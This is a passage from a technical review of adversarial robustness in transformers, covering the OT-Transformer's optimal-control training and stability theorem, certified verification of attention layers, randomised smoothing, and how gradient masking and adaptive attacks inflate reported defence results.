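Optimal control is the study of how to steer a system at the lowest total cost. Part of the cost usually depends on the path the system takes and part on its final state. For a spacecraft, these might be the fuel it burns and its distance from the intended orbit on arrival. If a network's layers are again treated as time steps, the weights steer the hidden states, and the prediction error is the cost of the final state. Ordinary training puts no cost on the path, so two networks count as equally good if their hidden states reach the same final state by different paths.

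Rodríguez Abella and colleagues recall that researchers noticed in the 1980s that backpropagation, the main method for training neural networks, is closely related to optimal control. Backpropagation works backwards from the output to find how a change at each layer would alter the final error. Optimal control uses a similar backward calculation to find how a change at an earlier time would alter the total cost.

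*OT-Transformer* (Kan, Li and Osher, 2025) proposes a model whose training penalises the movement of token representations through the network. *Optimal Control for Transformer Architectures* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory behind this model and tests it on language models with up to 124 million parameters. *An Optimal Control Approach To Transformer Training* (Akman, Saldı and Yüksel, 2026) also treats training as a control problem, but models the transformer as a system of particles that moves in discrete steps.

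Unlike PIDformer, the OT-Transformer uses no feedback, and its penalty acts only during training.

### The whole transformer as a velocity

Let X(t) contain the vectors of all tokens at time t. In the OT-Transformer these vectors follow the equation

dX/dt = f(X, t; θ)

where f is the entire stack of transformer blocks and θ contains their weights. An output layer then turns the final state X(T) into a prediction. In practice, the model takes M steps of length Δt = T/M:

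Xₘ₊₁ = Xₘ + Δt f(Xₘ, tₘ; θ)

At each step, the tokens pass through the whole stack, and the model adds a fraction of the result to the current state. Every step uses the same weights, so a few blocks can replace many layers. With T = 1 and a single step, the model is an ordinary transformer with one extra residual connection around the stack.

Training minimises the average, over all examples, of

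G(X_M, y) + (λΔt/2) Σₘ ‖f(Xₘ, tₘ; θ)‖F²

where G is the prediction error for the target y, λ is the strength of the penalty, and the sum runs over the M steps. The penalty comes from optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution of points to another at the lowest cost, which gives the model its name.

For example, suppose a state has to move from 0 to 2 in four steps of length 0.25. At a constant velocity of 2, the penalty with λ = 1 is 0.125 × (4 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 2. Velocities of 6, −2, 6 and −2 also move it to 2, but the penalty is 0.125 × (36 + 4 + 36 + 4) = 10. The penalty therefore favours direct paths at a steady speed, which a model can follow accurately with few steps.

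Kan and colleagues prove that the continuous-time training problem has exactly one best velocity if the penalty weight λ is above zero. Without the penalty, infinitely many velocities are equally good, and some are extremely large or irregular.

However, the penalty limits how large the velocity is, but not how abruptly it changes between neighbouring states. Suppose the velocity is +1 for every state above zero and −1 for every state below. Two states that start at 0.001 and −0.001 are 2.002 apart after one unit of time, although each moved in a straight line at constant speed. A classifier needs some separation of this kind between classes, and an attacker can exploit it.

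### The best path to a known target

For a given start and end, a straight path at constant speed has the lowest penalty. If a state moves from x₀ to z in time T, this penalty is λ‖z − x₀‖²/(2T). Finding the best path therefore comes down to choosing the end point z that minimises

G(z, y) + λ‖z − x₀‖²/(2T)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

z = x₀ − (T/λ) ∇G(z, y)

where ∇G is the gradient of the prediction error at the end point. Kan and colleagues reach the same formula with standard tools of optimal control, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation and the Pontryagin maximum principle.

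Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0, the target is 3, T is 1, and the prediction error is half the squared distance from the target. The best end point is 1 when λ = 2 and about 0.27 when λ = 10, because a larger λ penalises movement towards the target more heavily.

### The stability theorem

The main theorem compares the model's outputs for two inputs. Let L be the spectral norm of the output layer's weight matrix. If λ is greater than TL², the outputs ỹ₁ and ỹ₂ for embedded inputs X₁ and X₂ with targets y₁ and y₂ satisfy

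‖ỹ₁ − ỹ₂‖ ≤ (L‖X₁ − X₂‖F + (TL²/λ)‖y₁ − y₂‖) / (1 − TL²/λ)

With T = L = 1, raising λ from 2 to 10 reduces the factor on the input change from 2 to about 1.11, and the factor on the difference between targets from 1 to about 0.11.

The proof requires the prediction error to be a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the final state. The error is convex if the model feeds the final state directly into a linear output layer with a softmax, as Kan and colleagues assume for vision transformers and GPT-type models. It is generally not convex if the model passes the final state to a second transformer, the decoder.

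An adversarial perturbation should leave the correct answer unchanged, so the two targets are equal and the term for their difference is zero. The theorem therefore appears to guarantee robustness, and Kan and colleagues present it as support for robustness to noise and adversarial attacks.

But the best velocity in the proof depends on the target. In the one-number example with λ = 2, a state that starts at 0 moves to 1 if the target is 3 and to −1 if the target is −3. A trained network computes its velocity from the state and the time alone, so it can't produce both movements. Kan and colleagues prove that paths to the same target never cross, but the network would need two velocities for the same state and time wherever paths to different targets cross, as they can.

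The example also shows why the ideal model is stable. Its end point is (λx₀ + 3)/(λ + 1), so moving the start by 0.1 moves the end by about 0.067 at λ = 2 and 0.091 at λ = 10. The theorem's upper bounds are 0.2 and 0.111, so the actual sensitivity rises with λ while the bound falls. At λ = 0.01, where the theorem no longer applies, the end would move by only 0.001, because the model uses the target to bring every state almost all the way to it.

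Convexity alone ensures that two paths to the same target end no further apart than they started, for any positive λ. A real classifier lacks this guarantee, because if an attack moves an image into a region where the network has learned another class's velocity, the image follows that velocity.

The term for different targets matters near the boundary between classes. Classification targets are vectors with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere, so the targets of two classes are √2, or about 1.41, apart. At λ = 10, the outputs for two almost identical inputs from different classes can differ by at most 0.16, so the model cannot be both confident and correct on the two inputs. At λ = 2, the limit is 1.41, which rules out no answers. Kan and colleagues warn that the model becomes insensitive to its input if λ is too large.

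### From the ideal model to a trained one

The theorem would leave several gaps even if the best velocity did not depend on the target. One gap is that it starts from embedded inputs, the token vectors the first layer produces from pixels or words. As with JaSMin, that layer can amplify an attack before the theorem applies.

The theorem also describes the best velocity among a general class of functions. Kan and colleagues justify this by citing a proof that large enough transformers can approximate such functions. But a transformer of limited size may not be able to represent the best velocity, and even if it can, training may not find it.

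It is also unclear whether the experiments met the theorem's condition, because Kan and colleagues do not report L. With T = 1, the condition requires L to be below 0.1 for both image tasks (penalty strength λ = 0.01), about 0.71 for film reviews (λ = 0.5) and 1 for text generation (λ = 1). For the classification tasks, they chose the values of λ that gave the best performance.

They also extend the theorem to whole datasets. If the distribution of inputs shifts by a small distance, the distribution of outputs shifts by at most a fixed multiple of that distance. From this they derive a limit on the error for new data, but one of its terms shrinks only as fast as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of training examples and d is the number of dimensions. Their MNIST model represents an image as 16 patches of 64 numbers each, or 1,024 dimensions. Halving the term would take 2¹⁰²⁴ times as many images,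 unless the data effectively fill far fewer dimensions.

### Separating the penalty from the repeated steps

The OT-Transformer differs from an ordinary transformer in both its repeated steps and its penalty, so Kan and colleagues also trained versions without the penalty. The table gives the best test accuracy reached during training and the accuracy at the end, both in per cent. The 3D shapes are models of objects such as aeroplanes and furniture, which the network receives as clouds of points.

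| Task | Ordinary transformer | Repeated steps, no penalty | Repeated steps and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), best | 93.0 | 96.8 | 97.1 |
| Cats and dogs, best | 79.3 | 78.8 | 79.5 |
| Cats and dogs, end | 77.6 | 78.2 | 79.0 |
| Film reviews, best | 83.9 | 82.7 (λ = 0.001) | 84.6 |
| Film reviews, end | 83.7 | 82.1 (λ = 0.001) | 83.7 |
| 3D shapes, best | 87.4 | Training failed | 89.9 |
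| 3D shapes, end | 86.6 | Training failed | 89.3 |

On MNIST, the repeated steps added 3.8 points and the penalty only 0.3. The ordinary model had a single attention layer and no feed-forward layer, so passing the image through the block 20 times added depth. The penalty's contribution is close to the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.23 points without the penalty and 0.16 with it.

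On film reviews, the repeated steps lowered accuracy, and the penalty more than made up for the drop. The version without a penalty failed to train in all five runs, so Kan and colleagues used a version with a very weak penalty instead. The 1.9-point gain is therefore the difference between a weak and a strong penalty. Compared with the ordinary transformer, the full method gained 0.7 points at its best and nothing by the end of training.

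The penalty's clearest benefit is preventing failed training runs. Without it, gradients grew out of control on both film reviews and 3D shapes. The ordinary transformers trained successfully on the same tasks, so the penalty partly solves a problem that the repeated steps create. The stability theorem also generally doesn't cover models with a decoder, such as the 3D-shape model.

In an earlier design, the N-ODE Transformer, each block has its own differential equation, and the tokens follow one equation after another. On cats and dogs, its best score was 76.4% with or without the penalty, below that of the ordinary transformer. Kan and colleagues suggest that switching equations between blocks makes the tokens' path less smooth, which works against the penalty.

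### Language models and overfitting

The largest reported gain comes from a comparison with an overfitted model. Kan and colleagues trained nanoGPT, a small language model, to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. They report that the OT-Transformer reduced the final test loss by 46%, from 2.68 to 1.44. But the ordinary model had reached a loss of 1.47 earlier in training, before it began to overfit. Had they kept the model from that point, the OT-Transformer's loss would have been about 2% lower.

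Avoiding overfitting is still useful, because it makes the result depend less on when training stops. But the OT-Transformer also had 42% fewer parameters, which can itself reduce overfitting. Without a run that has the smaller size and repeated steps but no penalty, it is unclear how much the penalty contributed.

The other text experiments used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters in both versions. The table gives the test loss, for which lower is better.

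| Training text | Ordinary, best | OT-Transformer, best | Ordinary, end | OT-Transformer, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare, by character (nanoGPT) | 1.47 | 1.44 | 2.68 | 1.44 |
| Shakespeare, by word (GPT-2) | 4.91 | 4.87 | 5.18 | 4.96 |
| OpenWebText (GPT-2) | 3.20 | 3.02 | 3.21 | 3.03 |

The result on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about 9 billion tokens, is the most convincing. The loss falls by 5.6%, from 3.21 to 3.03, which reduces perplexity from about 24.8 to 20.7. The abstract of the conference version by Kan and colleagues gives 9.3% for GPT-2. Overfitting does not explain the result, because the best and final losses are almost equal. However, Kan and colleagues trained each version only once and did not test the repeated steps without the penalty.

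### The added computation

Calculating the penalty takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the velocities anyway. The repeated steps add much more, because each one runs the whole stack of blocks, and Kan and colleagues used 8 to 20 steps per input. For film reviews, they repeated three blocks eight times, which makes 24 block calculations, compared with six in the ordinary transformer. For cats and dogs, the model needed 100 instead of six. For GPT-2, they kept the 12 blocks and repeated them ten times, which raised the number from 12 to 120.

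A model with fewer parameters takes up less memory but can still be slower to run, because the extra computation is needed after training too. The GPT-2 comparison doesn't show whether an ordinary transformer would have done equally well with ten times the computation, for example with more layers or longer training.

If trained paths were as straight as those in the theory, one step would be enough. Kan and colleagues expect that fewer steps may suffice in practice but leave this to future work. Testing the same trained model with one step and with 20 would also show how closely its paths match the theory.

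### Noise tests and attacks

Kan and colleagues argue that good results on ordinary test data also reflect robustness, because real test data often differ from training data. Such results are weak evidence of robustness, given how badly conventionally trained vision transformers perform under small attacks.

Kan and colleagues' later tests with added noise are more relevant. In their conference slides, they describe four experiments with noise that was absent from the training data. They removed points from the 3D shapes, replaced random parts of the text for nanoGPT, and added Gaussian noise in one MNIST test and uniform noise in another. They report that the OT-Transformer did much better under heavy noise.

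This is evidence of robustness to random damage, although part of the advantage may come from the repeated steps, which produced most of the gain on clean MNIST images. Testing the unpenalised version under the same noise would show what the penalty adds.

None of the seven main experiments or the four noise tests uses an adversarial attack. To test resistance to attack, researchers would have to run a search such as PGD through all the repeated steps of the trained model. The penalty covers only the states that training examples pass through, and an attacker can look for inputs that lead to other states.

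## Can the robustness of an attention model be proved?

Researchers can prove that small attention models are robust to small input changes, but the proofs weaken quickly as models get deeper. A verifier published in 2026 handled complete text classifiers with up to six layers. Some image models have much stronger guarantees because they replace attention with a simpler operation. Randomised smoothing works with any architecture, but it may need to run the model thousands of times for each input, and its guarantee is only probabilistic.

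Certified robustness is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the model's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have such a proof. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower limit, because a failed proof doesn't show that an input is vulnerable.

### Carrying bounds through the network

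Bound propagation starts with the permitted range of each input number and calculates a range for every activation, layer by layer. If the correct class still has the highest score in the worst case the output ranges allow, no permitted change to the input can alter the answer.

The simplest version uses intervals. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, and a network computes a = x + 2 and b = x. The difference a − b is always 2. But with intervals, a is only known to lie between 1 and 3 and b between −1 and 1, so the difference could be anything from 0 to 4. Linear bounds avoid this loss of precision by expressing the limits on a and b in terms of x, which cancels in the subtraction.

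A feed-forward layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, and linear bounds pass through this step without error. Only the activation function adds some. In attention, a query entry q multiplies a key entry k, and both can change with the input. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, presented the first verifier for transformers, which encloses each such product between two planes. If q and k both lie between 1 and 3, the planes are

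q + k − 1 ≤ qk ≤ 3q + k − 3

At q = k = 2, the product is 4 and the lower and upper bounds are 3 and 5. At q = 3 and k = 1, the product is 3 but the upper bound is 7. The error is proportional to the product of the two ranges' widths, so halving both widths cuts it to a quarter.

An attention score adds up many of these products. With 64 entries, all at the midpoint of the same ranges, the upper bound is too high by 64, or by 8 after division by √64. The softmax then raises e to the power of the score, so the bound on the result is too high by a factor of at least about 3,000. The verifier then bounds the sum of the exponentials, the reciprocal of that sum, and the product of the reciprocal with each exponential. After the softmax, it also has to bound the product of the attention weights and the values.

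*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derived tighter bounds for the softmax, which made verification of small attention networks more precise, but left tight bounds for the products to future work.

The products are the harder part. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves this for a single attention head. If the query is fixed, an efficient algorithm can find the exact worst case. If the query can also vary and each token entry has its own range, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens, so probably no efficient algorithm solves every case exactly.

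### Verifying trained transformers

Shi and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers with one to three layers. They searched for the largest radius, measured as Euclidean distance, within which they could prove that moving one word's embedding wouldn't change the answer. The table gives average radii for ten Yelp reviews. The last column gives the distance to the closest real word that changes the answer, and the true safe radius can't be larger than this.

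| Layers | Interval bounds | Linear bounds | Closest harmful word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Linear bounds were far better than interval bounds, but the radius they certified was 85% smaller for models with three layers than for models with one. The distance to the closest harmful word hardly changed, which suggests that the bounds became looser, not that the models became more fragile. They may still have done so, because a harmful point in embedding space need not correspond to a real word.

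When two words could change, the average radius for the three-layer model fell to 0.035. Shi and colleagues also had to simplify layer normalisation by removing the division by the standard deviation, and they considered BERT too difficult to verify with tight bounds.

*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced a more precise verifier, DeepT, which uses zonotopes. A zonotope describes each activation as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, so two activations that depend on the same unknown remain linked in later calculations. DeepT's zonotopes can also limit the combined size of the unknowns, which suits perturbations with a limited Euclidean length.

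Bonaert and colleagues report average certified radii 28 times as large as those of the best earlier method. They also certified long texts in which an attacker could replace every word with any of its synonyms. Checking all the combinations one by one would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) improved the planes that enclose each product. In the example above, the upper plane 3q + k − 3 is exact at q = 1 and k = 3 but too high by 4 at q = 3 and k = 1. A second plane, q + 3k − 3, is too high by 4 at the first point and exact at the second. Taking whichever plane is lower at each point would be more precise, but the number of combinations would grow exponentially through the network. Their verifier, BuFFeT, instead uses a weighted average of the two planes for each product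 and adjusts the weights to raise the guaranteed margin.

Liu and colleagues tested ten models, including classifiers with up to six layers and TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. They changed one word at a time and limited the sum of the absolute changes to its embedding. BuFFeT certified about the same radii as the method of Shi and colleagues on one-layer models, and radii up to 3.6 times as large on six-layer models. Liu and colleagues did not compare BuFFeT with DeepT, so it is unclear which is more precise.

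Standard test problems for verifiers also use small transformers. The two vision transformers in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) have two and three layers and few attention heads. They replace layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which after training only multiplies by and adds fixed numbers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) also uses two shallow, narrow vision transformers and allows 100 seconds for each problem.

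Ataei analysed a larger model, GPT-2 small, but only one attention head at a time. Ordinary bound propagation adds up the worst cases of separate operations, even when no single input produces all of them. Ataei's method considers a head's scores and values together. Its bounds were tighter on every head than those of CROWN, a standard bound-propagation method, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

As the perturbation shrinks, the method's error falls with the square of its size, while the output's range falls only in proportion to it. The bound is therefore nearly exact for very small perturbations. However, the perturbations apply to the normalised tokens that enter each head, so the result does not certify GPT-2's answers to altered text.

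### Models designed for certification

If a model's Lipschitz constant L is known, the formula introduced earlier, margin/(√2 × L), gives a certified radius after a single run of the model, without a separate verifier. Training must also produce large margins, for instance with a loss that penalises any example whose margin is below √2 × L × ε, where ε is the desired radius.

According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, no transformer has yet been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. CertViT reduces the weights of a pretrained vision transformer, then adjusts them to recover accuracy. It uses L2 attention, whose Lipschitz bound grows with the number of tokens.

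*LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) instead replaces the attention in a vision transformer with an operation that shifts part of each position's vector to neighbouring positions. A shift moves numbers without enlarging them, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 for any image size. But which positions exchange information no longer depends on the image's content. The model keeps only the overall layout of a transformer, so its guarantees are not evidence that self-attention is robust.

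The shift design also works at a much larger scale. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built models with one to two billion parameters, using shifts instead of attention or convolution. On ImageNet, they report certified accuracy gains of up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models at a Euclidean radius of 1.

### Certified and measured accuracy

Menon and colleagues report certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for a Euclidean budget of 36/255, or about 0.14. The table gives the results in per cent. CHORD LiResNet is a convolutional network with about as many parameters as LipShiFT.

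| Dataset and model | Clean | Certified | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CertViT | 75.1 | 33.1 | Not given |
| CIFAR-10, LipShiFT | 71.8 | 63.2 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CHORD LiResNet | 87.0 | 78.1 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-100, CertViT | 46.2 | 9.1 | Not given |
| CIFAR-100, LipShiFT | 43.3 | 34.1 | 37.0 |
| CIFAR-100, CHORD LiResNet | 62.1 | 50.1 | 55.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, CertViT | 36.3 | 2.3 | Not given |
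| Tiny ImageNet, LipShiFT | 36.2 | 28.1 | 32.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, CHORD LiResNet | 48.4 | 37.0 | 42.9 |

If the certificates are valid, LipShiFT's true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 lies between 63.2% and 65.0%. Few models have such a narrow range. An adversarially trained transformer has only an upper limit on its robust accuracy, because adversarial training doesn't prove a lower one.

CertViT has similar clean accuracy to LipShiFT but far lower certified accuracy. This does not show that attention makes CertViT more fragile, because it may resist many attacks that its loose bounds can't rule out. Without a score under AutoAttack, the size of the gap between its certified and actual robustness is unknown.

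CHORD LiResNet did better than LipShiFT on every measure. It used extra computer-generated training images, while the LipShiFT models in the table did not. Adding such images raised LipShiFT's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 only to 65.2%, so the extra data explain little of the difference.

The budget is also small. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, twelve times the budget. The scores are therefore not comparable with the 49% that an adversarially trained ViT-B reached under AutoAttack at 8/255 per pixel value.

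LipShiFT's certificates may also be unreliable, because its Lipschitz constant relies on power iteration, which approaches a matrix's spectral norm from below. *Lipschitz Thinking* warns that stopping the iteration early makes the constant too small and the certified radius too large.

Menon and colleagues also multiply L by 1 minus the dropout rate when they test the model. At a rate of 0.5, this alone would double every certified radius. But the finished network doesn't use dropout, and its sensitivity falls only if it scales its signals by the same factor. Menon and colleagues attribute the high certified accuracy of models with more dropout to this adjustment.

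Software errors can invalidate a certificate even when the theorem behind it is correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes how faulty code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although researchers found many adversarial examples within that distance.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the analysis of attention altogether. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, runs the model on each copy and returns the most common answer. If p_A is the probability of the most common class under this noise and p_B that of the runner-up, the certified Euclidean radius is

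(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. It converts 0.5 to 0, for example, and 0.9 to 1.28. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.32.

The formula works because averaging over Gaussian noise smooths even a model whose output changes abruptly. Applying Φ⁻¹ to each averaged class probability gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the model. A perturbation of length r can therefore lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) and raise Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most r/σ each. The certified radius is the smallest r at which the two could become equal.

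The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates a lower limit from a sample. Suppose all the noisy copies receive the same answer, and we accept a 0.1% chance that the limit is wrong. With 100 copies, the limit is 0.933, which gives a radius of about 0.38 at σ = 0.25. With 10,000 copies, the limit rises to 0.9993 and the radius to 0.80. Using a hundred times as much computation therefore only roughly doubles the radius, even when the vote is unanimous.

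More noise also increases the radius if the vote stays the same, but it makes the copies harder to classify. A transformer that loses accuracy under heavy noise will have a less decisive vote or choose the wrong class, and a certificate for a wrong answer is useless. For text, the noise has to be added to the embeddings, so the guarantee covers a word substitution only if the new word's embedding lies within the certified radius.

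## Which gains hold against stronger attacks and unfamiliar data?

Of the remedies for attention, only adversarial training has produced large gains that have held up well against stronger attacks. The gains from sensitivity penalties and new attention formulas shrink to a few percentage points under AutoAttack, and the main image tests of ProTransformer and PIDformer did not use that attack. Gains on corrupted data can come simply from a model classifying better in general.

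### Four meanings of generalisation

Researchers use "generalisation" for at least four properties, and a method can have one without the others:

- Accuracy on fresh clean data. The OT-Transformer's higher test accuracy is a gain of this kind.
- Robustness to attacks that played no part in design or training. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 described earlier, for example, had little robustness to ℓ1 attacks.
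- Accuracy on corrupted or otherwise shifted data.
- Similar gains in larger models and on other tasks.

A method can appear to make a model more robust to corruption when it only improves the model in general. Govindarajan and colleagues tested QUEST on image segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel, and scored the overlap between predicted and true regions. QUEST raised a tiny transformer's score from 37.3 to 38.9 on clean images and from 32.2 to 33.6 under 16 types of corruption. With or without QUEST, the model lost about 14% of its clean score under corruption.

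QUEST's gains carried over to larger classifiers. Under PGD attacks, it raised accuracy by 1.6 points for ViT-Tiny, 3.0 for ViT-S and 2.1 for ViT-B. However, the AutoAttack results only go up to ViT-S.

Changing the dataset can reverse which of two models is more robust. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, an adversarially trained Swin-Ti transformer scored 44.0% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.0% for ResNet-50. On Imagenette, which has larger images, the transformer scored 71.8% and ResNet-50 61.0%.

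### How gradient masking inflates robust accuracy

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Most small changes in brightness don't change the code, so its slope is zero except at the thresholds, where the code jumps and the slope is undefined.

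Athalye and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 model that used thermometer encoding. They computed the model's answer with the real encoding but replaced it with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient, a technique they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). With a perturbation budget of about 8/255, the attack lowered the model's accuracy from 50% to 0%.

With adversarial training added, the defence had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack. BPDA, a stronger attack, lowered this to 30%, well below the 47% of an adversarially trained model without the encoding. Training had used a weaker attack developed with the defence, so the model never learned to resist BPDA.

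The original results already contained a warning. Adversarial images made with a different model had reduced accuracy to 67%, although an attacker with full access to the defended model should do at least as well as one without it. Athalye and colleagues list this among five signs of masked gradients:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the gradients succeeds more often than one with it.
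- An attack with an unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero.
- Random sampling finds errors that a gradient search misses.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs do not capture every case of masking, so their absence is not conclusive. For example, the accuracy of ProTransformer's image models falls as the budget grows, but that does not rule out masking.

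Several remedies for attention share features with the broken defences, and the table pairs each remedy with the defence it resembles. These similarities are a reason to test the remedies with the matching attack, but they aren't evidence that the remedies would fail.

| Obstacle for the attacker | Way round it | Defence and its accuracy before and after | Similar feature in an attention remedy |
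|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs with no useful slope | Use a smooth substitute for the gradient | Thermometer encoding: 50% to 0% | ProTransformer's MCP penalty, which ignores distant values |
| Randomness when the model runs | Average the gradient over many random draws | Random resizing and padding: 32.8% to 0% | SAFER's randomly altered copies of a text |
| Long loops of computation | Approximate the loop's gradient | PixelDefend: 46% to 9% | The self-healing controller's repeated passes |

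PixelDefend is especially relevant to run-time feedback because it shifts each image towards more probable ones under a generative model of clean images, much as the self-healing controller corrects hidden states. The attacks in the controller's main test were designed without taking the controller into account, so its scores can be compared with PixelDefend's scores from before the stronger attack.

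Athalye and colleagues also attacked Defense-GAN, which projects each image onto the set of images a generative model can produce. They found adversarial images within that set, which even a perfect projection would leave unchanged.

### Attacks written for the defence

An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence also tested it with an adaptive attack, but often not a good one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked 13 recent defences and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below the reported figure.

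The k-winners-take-all defence keeps the k largest outputs in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which outputs are kept, so the gradient is accurate only very close to the current image. Under attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255, its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. Those attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps and did not restart from other points.

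Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps and saw the loss fluctuate instead of rising steadily. They then followed the average gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, which smoothed out the jumps and showed the overall direction in which the loss increased. After 100 such steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary model and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

Regularisers that act only during training can also cause gradient masking, because they can produce a model whose loss is hard to search. One of the 13 defences replaced the usual cross-entropy loss and failed for a reason similar to that of k-winners-take-all. A network trained with JaSMin or SpecFormer could therefore still have masked gradients, even though its form is standard.

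Tramèr and colleagues argue that the published tests did not establish the value of the ideas behind the 13 defences, not that the ideas are worthless. They also argue that no automatic procedure can replace an attack designed for the particular defence. AutoAttack is a good minimum standard, but a defence that survives it may still fail against a tailored attack.

An attack on ProTransformer could run the MCP layer normally but use the L1 factors to compute the gradient. Because these factors never reach zero, the attacker could use the gradient to bring a distant value back within range.

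### A checklist for attention defences

These failures suggest five requirements for a convincing test:

1. Increase the number of attack steps until accuracy stops falling.
2. Restart the attack from several random points. Tramèr and colleagues note that repetition can often lower accuracy by ten percentage points or more.
3. Include an attack that doesn't use gradients.
4. Write at least one attack for the defence's own mechanism.
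5. Train the model with several random seeds and report how much the results vary.

An image should also count as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, as in AutoAttack. Suppose two attacks each leave a model with 600 correct answers out of 1,000. If they cause errors on entirely different images, the model classifies only 200 images correctly under both attacks, so its robust accuracy is at most 20%. Reporting the lower of the two separate scores would give 60%.

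The table applies the checklist to the main image tests of the attention defences described earlier. The entries for QUEST and elliptical attention are based on the set-up used by Govindarajan and colleagues.

| Defence | Attacks and steps | Budget | AutoAttack | Attack written for the defence | Model attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JaSMin | PGD, 4 steps; AutoAttack, 10 steps | 2/255 | Yes | No | ViT-B (86 million parameters) |
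| SpecFormer | PGD, 2 steps, or 20 after adversarial training | 2/255 or 8/255 | Only in a later retest | No | Up to ViT-B |
| Elliptical attention | FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, steps not given | 1/255 | Yes | No | ViT-Tiny (5.7 million) |
| QUEST | FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, steps not given | 1/255 | Up to ViT-S (22 million) | No | Up to ViT-L |
| ProTransformer | FGSM and PGD | Up to 8/255 | No | No | ViT on CIFAR-10 |
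| PIDformer | FGSM; PGD, 20 steps | 3/255 | No | No | DeiT-tiny (5.7 million) |
| OT-Transformer | None | None | No | No | None |

None of these tests meets all five requirements. JaSMin's comes closest, with AutoAttack and three training runs per setting, but it used few steps. Govindarajan and colleagues trained their tiny models three times and found that clean accuracy varied by 0.1 to 0.2 points, but they did not report how much accuracy under attack varied. QUEST's 0.7-point gain on ViT-Tiny under AutoAttack is therefore hard to distinguish from chance.

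In the retests described earlier, SpecFormer and elliptical attention mostly gained less than in their original papers. These retests are useful but not neutral, because each group was comparing an older method with its own. Adversarial training has better support, because Athalye and colleagues tried to break it along with the other defences but could not invalidate its claims and found no sign that it relied on masked gradients.

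### Overfitting to attacked training images

If adversarial training continues for too long, robust accuracy can keep rising on the training images but fall on new ones, a problem called robust overfitting. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) demonstrated it on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the error rate on attacked test images dropped just after the first reduction of the learning rate and then only increased.

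Early stopping removes much of the problem. With it, ordinary adversarial training had an error rate of 43.2% under PGD, about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a newer method. In another case, with an ℓ2 attack, early stopping lowered the error rate from 31.1% to 28.4%. That 2.7-point gain is about as large as the best AutoAttack gain from a new attention formula, so comparison with a baseline that trained too long could make a useless regulariser look effective.

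The evidence on transformers is mixed and mostly indirect. Singh and colleagues' ViT-S became more robust when trained for 300 epochs instead of 50, which suggests that 50 were too few.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a simplified vision transformer can fit its attacked training data almost perfectly and still make few errors on new attacked data. This requires a strong enough signal relative to the noise and a suitable perturbation size. Because the model is simplified, the result can't be used to decide when to stop training a full-sized transformer.

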